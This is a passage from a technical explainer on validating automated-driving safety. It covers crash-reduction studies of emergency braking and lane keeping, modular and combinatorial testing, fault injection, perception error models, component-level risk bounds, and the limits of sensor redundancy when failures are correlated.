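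| Conventional testing | The real car, with its tyres, sensors and software, in the runs that engineers carry out | Track time, equipment and staff for every run | The car may fail in conditions between or beyond the tested ones |

Testing needs many runs to rule out rare failures. By the 3/r rule from the mileage calculation, 300 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above one in 100 with 95% confidence, provided the runs are a fair sample of road conditions. But a track test can reveal faults missing from the model, such as a loose connector or a software error.

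*Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (Burgio, Ferrando and Villani, 2024) describes the practical obstacles to using formal methods. Ordinary engineering teams rarely have the necessary training in logic. The number of possible states grows exponentially as components interact, and engineers who simplify the model to cope may leave out critical behaviour. When a tool finds a violation, it may not show how to correct it.

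These problems are smaller for a single module, which is a good reason to apply formal methods there first. Contracts also help when modules come from different companies, because a car maker can check that one module's guarantees match the next one's assumptions without seeing the code in either. It still needs evidence that each module meets its contract. Burgio and colleagues propose monitoring the contracts while the system runs, but they note that uncertain outputs from machine learning make this harder. They conclude that engineers need to combine formal verification with testing.

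### What emergency braking and lane keeping achieve on the road

Automatic emergency braking has been in ordinary cars long enough to have a measurable effect on crashes. Some of the best evidence comes from PARTS, a partnership in which car makers share data with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Its 2025 report, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers with police crash reports from 16 states.

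The study had no record of each car's mileage, so it used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a measure of exposure to traffic. Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 115,248 times and were struck from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.76 for cars without it. These raw ratios imply a reduction of 58%. After adjusting for differences between drivers, roads and vehicles, PARTS estimated the reduction at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%.

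This method works only if emergency braking does not change how often other drivers hit the car from behind. If false braking caused more of those crashes, the calculation would count them as extra exposure and overstate the benefit. The 49% is therefore evidence about missed braking, and engineers need other data to judge false braking.

The systems have improved, reducing crashes by 46% in model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in 2021–2023. They work less well in bad weather, in the dark and on bends, and when the vehicle ahead is a motorcycle, bus or large lorry. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found a 55% reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries, but only a 42% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems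 may not be designed to handle.

*Advanced driver assistance*, an overview by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also reports that automatic braking with a collision warning halves rear-end crashes, while a warning alone prevents 27% of them. Insurance claims fall by less because they include many other kinds of accident. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), a study by the Highway Loss Data Institute found 13% fewer property damage claims for cars with emergency braking alone. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) adds that this study covered Mazdas and that the benefits grew as the cars combined more features.

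The evidence on pedestrians is less consistent. IIHS reports a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, but PARTS found only a 9% reduction in crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, with a confidence interval of 3% to 14%. The two studies covered different vehicles and crashes, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The systems seem to help, though probably much less than they do with cars ahead.

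Lane keeping has a smaller measured effect. PARTS looked at crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. A lane departure warning alone made no statistically significant difference. Cars that could also steer back into the lane had 5% fewer of these crashes, and cars with lane centring as well had 4% fewer. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 9% and 11%.

PARTS knew only which features a car had when it left the factory. Drivers often switch lane keeping off, so it may prevent more crashes when it is on than PARTS measured. But some apparent effects are too large. IIHS found that Nissan Rogues with lane departure prevention and ProPILOT Assist, which combines lane centring and cruise control, had 44% fewer lane departure crashes than unequipped vehicles. The apparent benefit of ProPILOT was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use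 it and its lane centring often doesn't work. IIHS therefore suspected that the benefit came from other differences between the cars or their drivers, possibly including better headlights.

### Why the proof does not predict the crash figures

A controller proof covers only the cases where its assumptions hold, but a crash study also includes the cases where they don't. Suppose a lane-keeping controller prevents every road departure for which its assumptions hold. If drivers leave it on in half of all cars, and the markings, speed and grip are within its limits in a fifth of departures, it prevents only 10% of them. These numbers are invented, but they show how a perfect controller could prevent only a single-digit or low double-digit percentage of departures. Improving the controller would not raise that percentage, but a camera that could read worn markings might raise it a lot.

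A controller can also prevent half of all rear-end crashes without a proof. PARTS measured a mixture of production designs and didn't separate them by how their makers had verified them. Track results are somewhat more informative than proofs about how well a car prevents crashes on the road. In one NHTSA test, a car travelling at 45 mph approaches a vehicle travelling at 20 mph and has to brake without help from the driver. PARTS found that models that failed this test prevented fewer crashes than average, probably because the test includes the sensors and brakes as well as the controller.

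All these figures also come from cars with human drivers, who brake for most hazards themselves. Emergency braking is needed only for the few they miss, and preventing half of the resulting crashes is a large benefit. A driverless car has to respond to every hazard on its own. Its braking module might have to meet a limit such as one missed stop per 50 million hours, the figure calculated earlier, and engineers can't tell from the 49% reduction whether it does.

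## Using component failure modes to reduce the number of tests

One proof can cover every speed and distance in a braking model, but nobody has a similar proof for how a camera performs in the rain. Engineers have to test most of a self-driving car in particular combinations of conditions. If twelve conditions matter, such as the car's speed, the height of the sun, the amount of rain and the distance to the vehicle in front, and engineers try ten values of each, there are 10¹² combinations. Running them all would take about 2,700 years at a million simulated tests a day.

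### Testing modules separately

Many conditions affect only some of the modules. The height of the sun matters to a camera but not to the brakes. Suppose the car has three modules, two of the twelve conditions affect all three, and the other ten divide into groups of four, three and three that affect one module each. One module then depends on six conditions and the other two on five. Testing each module under every combination of its own conditions takes

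10⁶ + 10⁵ + 10⁵ = 1.2 million tests

or a little over a day at the same rate.

The saving shrinks as the modules share more conditions. The table divides the unshared conditions equally among the three modules.

| Conditions that affect all three modules | Conditions per module | Tests for the three modules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 million |
| 6 | 8 | 300 million |
| 9 | 10 | 30 billion |
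| 12 | 12 | 3 trillion |

Every three extra conditions that the modules share multiply the number of tests by 100. If all twelve conditions affect every module, testing the modules separately takes three times as many tests as testing the whole car. Engineers can confine the effect of the sun's angle to perception, but speed also affects planning and braking.

### Failure modes as test inputs

The sun doesn't affect the planner directly, but it can cause errors in the object list the planner receives. If engineers test the planner only with correct lists, they won't find out what it does when the camera module misses a pedestrian. They also can't test every possible image, since even a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰.

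Many causes produce the same wrong output. Low sun, a dirty lens and an unusual coat can each remove a pedestrian from the list of detected objects. If the planner is deterministic, engineers can test its response to the missing pedestrian once instead of repeating the test for every cause.

Suppose camera, radar and lidar each have their own perception module, and each module has five failure modes: giving no output, reporting late, missing an object, reporting an object that isn't there, and giving the wrong distance. Counting normal operation, each module has six states, so the three modules have 6³ = 216 joint states. Engineers can test the planner against all 216 in one driving situation, such as a lorry stopped in the lane. A thousand situations would take 216,000 tests.

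The 216 states include every case in which several modules fail together, so the tests cover the camera and lidar failing at once even if nobody realised that fog can affect both. Most of the states are rare. One module fails in 15 of them, two fail in 75, and all three fail in 125. Engineers may be able to skip some of these tests, depending on the probabilities of failure.

The method works only if the list of failure modes is complete. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik et al., 2020) sorts errors in an object list into four types: a missing object, a false object, a wrong class, and a wrong value for a property such as position or size. Almost any difference between the real objects and the reported ones fits one of these types, so a complete list of types is fairly easy to make. But errors of the same type can differ in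 size and duration. A position can be wrong by ten centimetres or ten metres, and an object can be missing for a tenth of a second or permanently.

The duration of a detection failure matters a lot. Two perception modules might each detect the vehicle ahead 90% of the time, but one loses it for 0.1 seconds in every second and the other for 3 seconds in every 30. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 2 metres during the short gap and 60 metres during the long one.

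Piazzoni and colleagues tested this effect on the planner of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. In simulation, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while a program removed that vehicle from the object list for varying lengths of time. Collisions became less frequent as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but not beyond that. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. With short enough gaps, the car could avoid a collision even when its detection rate was low.

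A pedestrian crossing the road produced the opposite pattern. The program reported the pedestrian in every frame, but sometimes as a new object, so Apollo lost the history it needed to estimate the pedestrian's speed. As the chance of this error approached one half per frame, Apollo could no longer predict the pedestrian's path and didn't brake. Frequent brief errors had been fairly harmless when Apollo was following another vehicle, because that vehicle was already in the car's path, but with the pedestrian Apollo had to predict that the paths would cross. A list that described each frame separately would miss this failure, since the pedestrian was in the right place in every frame.

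Adding duration and timing makes the list much longer. If each of the five failure modes can have four durations and five start times, a module has 100 ways to fail. Including normal operation, three modules have 101³ joint states, or just over a million per driving situation. Testing only one failing module at a time would reduce this to 301 but would miss every case in which two or more modules fail together.

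### Covering combinations without testing them all

Engineers can also reduce the number of tests by assuming that no failure needs more than a few conditions to trigger it. A set of tests has t-wise coverage if, for any t conditions, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. Suppose the weather is dry or wet, the time is day or night, and the vehicle ahead is a car or a lorry. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough for 2-wise coverage:

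| Weather | Time | Vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Day | Car |
| Dry | Night | Lorry |
| Wet | Day | Lorry |
| Wet | Night | Car |

These tests will reveal a failure that happens whenever the road is wet at night, but they will miss one that happens only when a lorry is also present.

A test set with t-wise coverage has to contain every combination of values for every group of t conditions. It therefore needs at least as many tests as there are combinations for the t conditions with the most values. For twelve conditions with ten values each, 3-wise coverage takes at least 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 tests.

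Testing modules separately saves more tests when engineers need high coverage, unless they can accept lower coverage for the modules than for the car. With 3-wise coverage, three modules would need at least 1,000 tests each, or 3,000 in total, which is more than the whole car would need. With 10-wise coverage, the car would need at least 10¹⁰ tests, while the modules in the 4/3/3 example would need only 1.2 million, because that number covers every combination of their conditions.

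### A motorway system in nine scenarios

*Functional decomposition* (Amersbach and Winner, 2019) estimated the reduction in tests for an automated motorway driving system. It compared testing the complete system with separately testing its functional layers, the stages from sensor view to braking described earlier. The nine scenarios included following another vehicle, changing lanes, responding to a cut-in and approaching the end of a traffic jam. Eight came from PEGASUS, a German research project, and the ninth represented a 2016 Tesla crash in Switzerland.

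Testing every combination of the conditions Amersbach and Winner listed would have taken around 10³¹ tests. To choose a lower coverage, they turned to Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, who in 2004 had examined error reports from several fields and found no failure that needed a combination of more than six conditions. No such data existed for automated driving, so Amersbach and Winner assumed that 3-wise coverage would be enough in the best case and 10-wise in the worst.

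They identified three sources of savings. Each layer depends on only some of the conditions, as in the counting example. Simpler parts may also need lower coverage than the complete system. Finally, engineers can test perception once for a group of similar scenarios, because conditions such as the position of the sun have the same range of values whether the car is changing lanes or following a lorry.

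| Source of the saving | Effect at low coverage | Effect at high coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer conditions per layer | Increases the number of tests | Roughly halves it |
| Lower coverage for simpler parts | Divides it by about ten if t falls by one | Same |
| Shared perception tests | More than halves it | Increases it at 9-wise and above |

Shared perception tests stop reducing the number of tests at high coverage because a combined scenario must include every condition from the scenarios it replaces. As the conditions in one scenario are divided more finely, the number of combinations can grow faster than the amount of repeated testing falls.

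Together, the three sources reduced the test set from 6.8 million cases to 50,000 at 3-wise coverage, and from 6.7 × 10¹⁴ to 3.1 × 10¹³ at 10-wise. At a million tests a day, the reduced 3-wise set would take just over an hour, but the reduced 10-wise set would still take about 85,000 years.

The lower figure is encouraging but depends on the best-case assumption about coverage. A 3-wise test set could miss failures that need four, five or six conditions, like some in the older data.

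At 10-wise coverage, most of the reduction in tests comes from assuming that simpler parts need less coverage. This assumption contributes a factor of about 10 to a roughly 20-fold reduction, so without it the number of tests would fall by only about half. The assumption is plausible, since a brake controller has fewer interacting parts than a car, but Amersbach and Winner had no failure data for automated driving systems or their layers to check it against.

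They also had to assume which conditions mattered and how many values to give each. They called these choices slightly arbitrary but expected that different ones would have little effect on the relative saving. Amersbach was more cautious in his dissertation the following year. He concluded that the possible reduction depends strongly on both the coverage and how the conditions are divided into values, and he left the right choice of both for further research.

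Weber, Frerichs and Eberle, in *Which Scenarios Need to be Tested to Ensure Automated Driving Safety*, got a similar result from two scenarios, a cut-in with 22 conditions and a dissolving traffic jam with 18. Separate testing cut the number of cases by a factor of about 45 at 3-wise coverage, to 30,000, and by a factor of 30 at 10-wise, to 3 × 10¹². They described the remaining number as "still challenging". Since they used the same method, their result supports the arithmetic but doesn't show that the smaller test sets find the same faults.

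Weber and colleagues improved on the choice of test values. They simulated traffic on 3.7 km of motorway near Frankfurt and found that experts would have found it very hard to predict the ranges and frequencies of the conditions. They then divided each range into equally likely bands and used the median of each band as the test value. This puts most test values in the most common conditions, which can be a problem when the danger lies at the extremes. With ten bands, the closest cut-in tested would be closer than 95% of cut-ins, and none of the most dangerous 5% would be tested.

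Choosing the values well doesn't show that testing the layers can replace testing the complete system, which Amersbach and Winner say still has to be proven. Separate tests can't reveal failures that arise between modules when none of them is faulty, so the reduced number of tests is at best an estimate of the work of testing the layers, and some system tests still have to be added.

### Searching for dangerous faults

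Counting methods give every combination equal priority, although most faults do no harm. If a module briefly requests too much throttle on an empty road, the car speeds up slightly, then corrects itself. The same fault could cause a crash if another vehicle has just cut in. Engineers can look for such moments with fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting a value in a running system and observing the result.

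Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, built DriveFI for this purpose. They tested Apollo and NVIDIA's DriveAV in six simulated scenarios, three for each system. Their 41 fault types included setting the brake command to its maximum, doubling a measured distance and deleting an obstacle from the object list. They counted a hazard when the car came within a metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or strayed more than 80 cm from the centre of its lane.

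Injecting 5,000 random faults over several weeks revealed no hazards. Some faults flipped single bits in the graphics processor, but only about 2% of these flips changed a driving command. The systems also received new sensor data several times a second, so a correct value usually replaced a wrong one before the car had moved far.

DriveFI then used a guided search based on the margin from the braking proof, which is the free distance ahead minus the stopping distance. It first recorded each scenario without faults. For every camera frame and fault type, a statistical model of the driving system predicted the car's speed, position and heading one step later if the fault were present. DriveFI recalculated the margin from this prediction and ran the full simulation only for faults predicted to turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

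In one example, the car was travelling at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle cut in and reduced the margin from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, and the car crashed. A random search would have had to choose the right fault and the right frame to find this crash.

In three Apollo scenarios with 7,200 frames in total, the search selected 561 faults in under four hours. In the full simulation, 460 of them caused hazards, all within 68 frames. Many of these frames came when Apollo first registered a pedestrian or began to brake. Of the 561 selected faults, 24% affected the throttle command. The search selected fewer than half of the fault types.

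Jha and colleagues report that their guided search was 3,690 times faster than testing all 98,400 faults in one scenario, which would have taken 615 days. The reported speedup excludes the 54 hours they spent simulating the selected faults. With those hours included, the search was about 250 times faster.

The comparison with random testing also needs a correction. The three scenarios had 295,200 possible faults, of which at least 460, or about one in 640, were hazardous. If Jha and colleagues had drawn 5,000 faults at random from that list, they could have expected to find about eight hazards. Their actual random tests found none, partly because they included the bit flips and faults in other scenarios. Still, at nine minutes per simulation, a random search of the list would take about four days per hazard.

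The guided search can also miss hazards, because it considers only the fault types on the list and looks for single faults that make the car unsafe almost at once. In separate tests with longer faults, a maximum throttle command held for 20 consecutive frames put Apollo in an unsafe state. Nobody simulated all the rejected faults, so the number of hazards the search missed is unknown.

Engineers can't simply reuse one car's list of dangerous faults for another. Deleting an obstacle or a lane marking was more dangerous in Apollo than in DriveAV. Jha and colleagues attribute this partly to the scenarios and partly to a separate DriveAV module that detects drivable space, which can keep the car clear of an obstacle even when the obstacle is missing from the object list.

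### Realistic errors for the planner

Fault injection shows which errors would be dangerous, but a fault that sets a distance to double its true value may not resemble anything a real sensor does. For realistic tests, engineers can use a perception error model. It takes the true positions of objects in a simulator and produces the list that a real perception system might have reported:

reported objects = real objects + error

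The planner receives this list instead of its usual perception module's output, so engineers don't need to simulate camera images and lidar signals, which takes a lot of computing power and still doesn't reproduce real sensors well.

*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) built such models by running Apollo's perception software on drives from nuScenes and comparing its output with the true positions of the objects, which people had already marked. nuScenes is a public collection of 1,000 drives, each 20 seconds long, recorded in Boston and Singapore.

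The model divides the area around the car into zones by distance and direction, and each zone into four levels of visibility. For each combination, it uses two estimates, the probability that the software will keep detecting an object it has just detected and the probability that the software will find one it has just missed. Five more numbers describe the errors in distance and direction. The model therefore produces gaps in detection that last for a while, and more errors for distant or half-hidden objects.

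They made three versions, one for a camera alone, one for lidar alone, and one for camera, lidar and radar together. Each version then provided the input to Apollo's planner in three simulated situations, each run 500 times. The table shows how often the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or vehicle ahead.

| Situation | Camera only | Lidar only | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
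| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the other versions. It failed because its position errors were so large that the planner did not predict the collision, and comparing detection rates would not have revealed the problem. Adding a slower vehicle made the pedestrian situation safer, because the car drove more slowly behind it. Engineers therefore can't assume that the situation with the most obstacles is the hardest and test only that one.

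By the 3/r rule, 500 runs without a failure only rule out a failure rate above 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Even that assumes the model's errors are realistic. Piazzoni and colleagues note that a full check would require physical tests to see whether the car behaves the same way with the model as with its real sensors.

This model also never produces false objects, so engineers can't use it to test false braking. And nuScenes gives the true positions only twice a second, so a model fitted to them can't describe gaps shorter than half a second.

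Long gaps in detection may be a bigger problem, because in this model the chance of finding a missed object again doesn't depend on how long the software has missed it. If that chance is 50% at each half-second step, an object the software has just lost has only about a one in 1,000 chance of staying undetected for another ten steps, or five seconds. But a camera system that mistakes a white trailer for sky may make the same mistake in every frame until the car hits it. The model sorts objects by position and visibility, not by appearance, so it averages errors on the white trailer with errors on ordinary vehicles. Engineers would need to add such persistent errors to the model by hand.

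### Removing what a requirement does not depend on

Engineers can divide the traffic around the car much as they divide the car itself. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020), Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer studied a car turning left at a junction among four other vehicles. Each vehicle had 900 possible states, which were the combinations of 15 positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and an indicator that was on or off. Together, the five vehicles had 900⁵ joint states, or about 6 × 10¹⁴. Pairing the car with one other vehicle at a time leaves four problems of 810,000 states each.

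For each pair, a computer can work backwards from the collisions to find the states that lead to them. But looking at each pair separately leaves out how the other vehicles affect one another, for example when one brakes and forces the next to brake. Corso and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulations of the whole scene to combine and correct the four answers. The method found more failures than the searches they compared it with, though it still needed some tests of the whole scene.

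A more drastic reduction keeps only the parts of a vehicle that can affect one safety requirement. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (Sayom and Garcia, 2025) demonstrated this on a simulated drone with an emergency parachute. The requirement was that the parachute must open within a set time whenever the drone is in the air with a low battery. The control software had a known bug that blocked the parachute when the drone was outside a certain range of heights.

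Sayom and Garcia kept two of the drone's control modes, ordinary navigation and parachute descent, and removed the idle, take-off and landing modes. They reduced the physics to battery level and height. A run took over 24 seconds in the full simulation and less than half a second in the reduced version. The bug appeared in 80 of 200 runs with varied heights, battery levels and settings, and in none of 200 runs after they corrected the software.

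This is a small demonstration, with one drone, one requirement and one bug. Sayom and Garcia also knew about the bug beforehand, which made it easier to decide what to keep. The requirement also applies during take-off and landing, when the drone is in the air, but the reduced version can't show a violation in either mode.

For a car, the requirement might be that it never hits a stationary lorry in its lane. Engineers could safely leave out the entertainment system and probably the choice of route, but they would have to keep everything that affects speed, braking and reporting range. If they treated road grip as fixed, the reduced car could pass every test, but the real one could still hit the lorry on a wet road.

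## Calculating vehicle-level risk from component evidence

Module tests can show how often perception misses an object, but approval depends on how often the whole car crashes. To calculate the crash rate from the miss rate, engineers also need to know how often the car meets an object and whether anything else can prevent the collision. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) works through this calculation for a deliberately simple car.

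### A car that brakes for stationary objects

The car drives at a constant speed along a straight, single-lane road where stationary objects sometimes appear. Several times a second, its perception module estimates the distance to the nearest object, using only the latest sensor data. If an estimate falls below a threshold c, the car brakes fully and stops within a distance b. The threshold is longer than the braking distance, so the car has a buffer of c − b metres in which to detect the object. At 30 m/s, with b = 75 metres and c = 90 metres, the buffer is 15 metres. A module that produces ten estimates a second has five chances to trigger the brakes in time.

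Over any stretch of road,

expected collisions = expected objects × P(hit)

where P(hit) is the chance that the car hits an object picked at random from that road. The car hits the object only if every estimate in the buffer is above c, even though the object is closer than that. The chance that all the estimates are wrong can't exceed the chance that any particular one is wrong, so the most reliable estimate sets a limit:

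P(hit) ≤ min(q₁, …, q_k)

where k is the number of estimates in the buffer and q_j is the chance that estimate j is above c. Combining the two lines gives

expected collisions ≤ expected objects × min(q₁, …, q_k)

In Vaicenavicius and colleagues' example, the road has fewer than 0.01 objects per km and the module misses less than 0.1% of them. The car therefore has fewer than 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ collisions per km, or less than one per 100,000 km.

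This limit does not assume that having several chances lowers the car's risk. If five estimates were each wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong only once in 100,000 approaches. But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, and engineers know little about how errors in the estimates depend on each other. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which all the other estimates are wrong whenever the most reliable one is, as could happen with the white trailer.

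To prove that a car is unsafe, they make the opposite assumption, that errors in neighbouring frames are independent. Such errors probably tend to occur together, so independence is the most favourable case a developer can reasonably hope for. Suppose the module makes three estimates per object, each wrong 10% of the time, the car meets 0.01 objects per km, and a collision happens only when all three estimates are wrong. The collision rate is then one per 100,000 km if the errors are independent and one per 1,000 km if they always coincide. If the target is one per 10,000 km, we can't tell from these data whether the car meets it.

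The model also leaves out the danger of false braking, so a module that reported an object in every frame would pass. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest a separate limit for false braking, calculated from how often its triggering conditions occur and how often they cause a false stop. They warn that brute-force testing may be the only way to find rare combinations of conditions that cause failures in black-box systems.

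### Combining confidence levels

The limits on objects and misses both come from samples, so either could be wrong. Let α₁ be the chance that the sampling method gives a false limit on objects, and α₂ the same chance for misses. The limit on collisions can be false only if at least one of the other two is false, and the chance of that is at most α₁ + α₂. Two limits at 97.5% confidence therefore give a limit on collisions at 95% confidence.

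If the two sets of data are independent, the chance of at least one false limit is slightly smaller, at α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂, so each limit needs 97.47% confidence instead of 97.5%.

A more realistic car has more modules that can fail. If planning and braking can also cause a collision,

P(hit) ≤ p_perception + p_planning + p_braking

Suppose the total must stay below 0.001 and engineers divide it equally among three modules, so that each may fail at most once in 3,000 approaches. Including the limit on objects, they must now establish four limits, each at 98.75% confidence. Each module needs ln(80) × 3,000, or about 13,000, tests without a failure, whereas perception alone needed ln(40) × 1,000, or about 3,700. Most of the increase comes from dividing the permitted risk. Raising the confidence adds relatively few tests. Even ten limits at 99.5% each would require only 5.3/p failure-free tests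 per module, where p is its permitted failure rate, compared with 3/p for a single limit at 95%.

### Where the saving comes from

Proving directly that the car has fewer than 10⁻⁵ collisions per km takes about 300,000 km without a collision, by the 3/r rule from the mileage calculation. At 0.01 objects per km, the car meets about 3,000 objects over that distance. Proving that the module misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 objects, also at 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 successful approaches. Both tests need the same number of encounters, but engineers testing the module don't have to drive an average of 100 km between objects.

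If the tests have to allow for some failures, the modular method can even need more encounters. Vaicenavicius and colleagues consider limits of 0.001 objects per km and 0.001 misses per object, when the true values are half those limits. Engineers need about 24,700 approaches and an object count from 24,700 km of road for 95% confidence overall and an 80% chance of establishing each limit. If the two data sets are independent, engineers have a 64% chance of establishing both limits.

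A direct test with about the same chance of success would require driving 4.7 million km with no more than one collision, and the car would meet only about 2,400 objects. The modular method requires ten times as many encounters because it has to prove two limits, each only twice the true value. The direct test has to prove only one limit, which is four times the true collision rate if every miss causes a collision, and a larger gap is easier to demonstrate. But the modular method needs only about half a per cent of the road distance, and another vehicle can do the counting.

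Engineers can stage the approaches on a track. They can also record the approaches once and replay them through each new version of the perception software, because in this model the car's motion doesn't depend on perception until it brakes. The object count may come from public data and remains valid after a software update. Vaicenavicius and colleagues add that a limit on distance errors established for emergency braking might be reusable for cruise control that uses the same camera.

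All of this evidence has to represent conditions on the road. Suppose one in ten objects on the road is a dark tyre, and the module misses 2% of dark tyres and nothing else. Its miss rate on the road is 0.2%, twice the limit of 0.1%. In a staged test where only one in a hundred objects is a dark tyre, the expected miss rate is 0.02%, so the module will probably pass. Making 3,000 approaches to the same dummy on the same afternoon also gives far less evidence than 3,000 independent tests. When engineers take frames from road recordings, they must not choose only those in which the module reported a nearby object, because that would leave out the misses.

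### When two channels fail together

An obvious way to reduce missed objects is to add a second sensing channel. Suppose each channel misses one object in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same object with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. If the failures have a correlation of ρ, the probability is approximately

P(both fail) ≈ p² + ρp

With p = 10⁻⁴ and ρ = 0.01, the probability that both channels fail is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher than for independent channels. Even this small correlation raises the chance that one channel fails when the other does from 0.01% to about 1%.

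The benefit also depends on how the car combines the channels. The table assumes that each channel has a 10⁻⁴ chance of missing a real object and a 10⁻⁴ chance of reporting an object that isn't there, and that all errors are independent.

| The car brakes when | Missed object | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| Its only channel reports an object | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Either of two channels does | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
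| Both of two channels do | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| At least two of three channels do | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. This can happen even when the channels share no hardware. Suppose one approach in 1,000 is in dense fog. A camera and a lidar each miss 10% of objects in the fog and none in clear air, so each misses one object in 10,000 overall. Even if their errors within the fog are independent, both miss the same object with probability 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the 10⁻⁸ for fully independent channels.

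### Independently written programs

Deterministic software can have common-cause failures too. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority's answer. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

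Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. The accepted programs then ran on a million more tests. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

At least two programs failed in 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

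About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, so rounding gave wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. The shared failures also involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

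The experiment covered only one problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long and written mostly by students with little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They claimed only that reliability may be lower than independence predicts, not that extra versions are useless. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions easy to write. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with generating many programs from one specification.

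### Mobileye's case for separate sensing channels

Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, relies on redundancy to reduce its test mileage. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues for three sensing subsystems with a majority vote. The target is at most 10⁻⁹ safety-critical sensing errors per hour. Checking this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving.

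The argument doesn't require perfect independence. It assumes that any two subsystems make the same type of error together with probability at most cp², where p is the highest error rate of any subsystem and c is a constant. Three different pairs can outvote the remaining subsystem, and there are two types of error, missed dangers and false ones. The chance of a wrong decision is therefore at most

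3cp² + 3cp² = 6cp²

If c = 1, each subsystem is allowed to make each type of error about once in 77,000 hours. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* therefore estimates that testing requires on the order of 10⁵ examples instead of 10⁹.

But c may be far from 1. If errors at this rate had a correlation of 0.01, c would be about 780, and the limit would rise to nearly 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The argument for a small c is that the sensors have different physical weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite weakness. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it may make the camera miss a real object and the lidar report a false one. These are different types of error, so the two subsystems don't outvote the third together.

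This makes a small c plausible for some causes, but it isn't a measurement. Dense fog also weakens lidar returns, so a lidar can miss the same object as the camera. A pedestrian behind a parked van may be hidden from every sensor on the car.

Mobileye now describes two channels, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. Each must detect everything relevant and build its own model of the surroundings. Many other developers combine the sensor data into one model, and Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) argues that sensors used this way complement each other but don't provide a full backup. To test its separation, Mobileye ran one development fleet on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. These fleets can show that each channel can drive by itself, but not how often both would fail in the same place, because the channels were driven separately.

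Mobileye's safety methodology multiplies the two channels' miss probabilities, as if the channels were independent. *True Redundancy* puts the validation needed at tens of thousands of hours per channel, compared with hundreds of millions for a system with a single combined model. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the arrangement to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. The comparison is fair for software crashes, but it leaves out shared external causes of failure, such as a tunnel where both phones lose their signal.

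### Measuring correlated perception errors

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) calculates how much of this saving remains when the subsystems' errors are correlated. In the paper's most favourable case, testing a perception system directly would require 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but with a correlation of 0.01 the figure would be 37 billion. At the paper's lowest estimate of about €0.78 per frame, labelling would cost roughly €40 million for the independent subsystems and €29 billion for the correlated ones.

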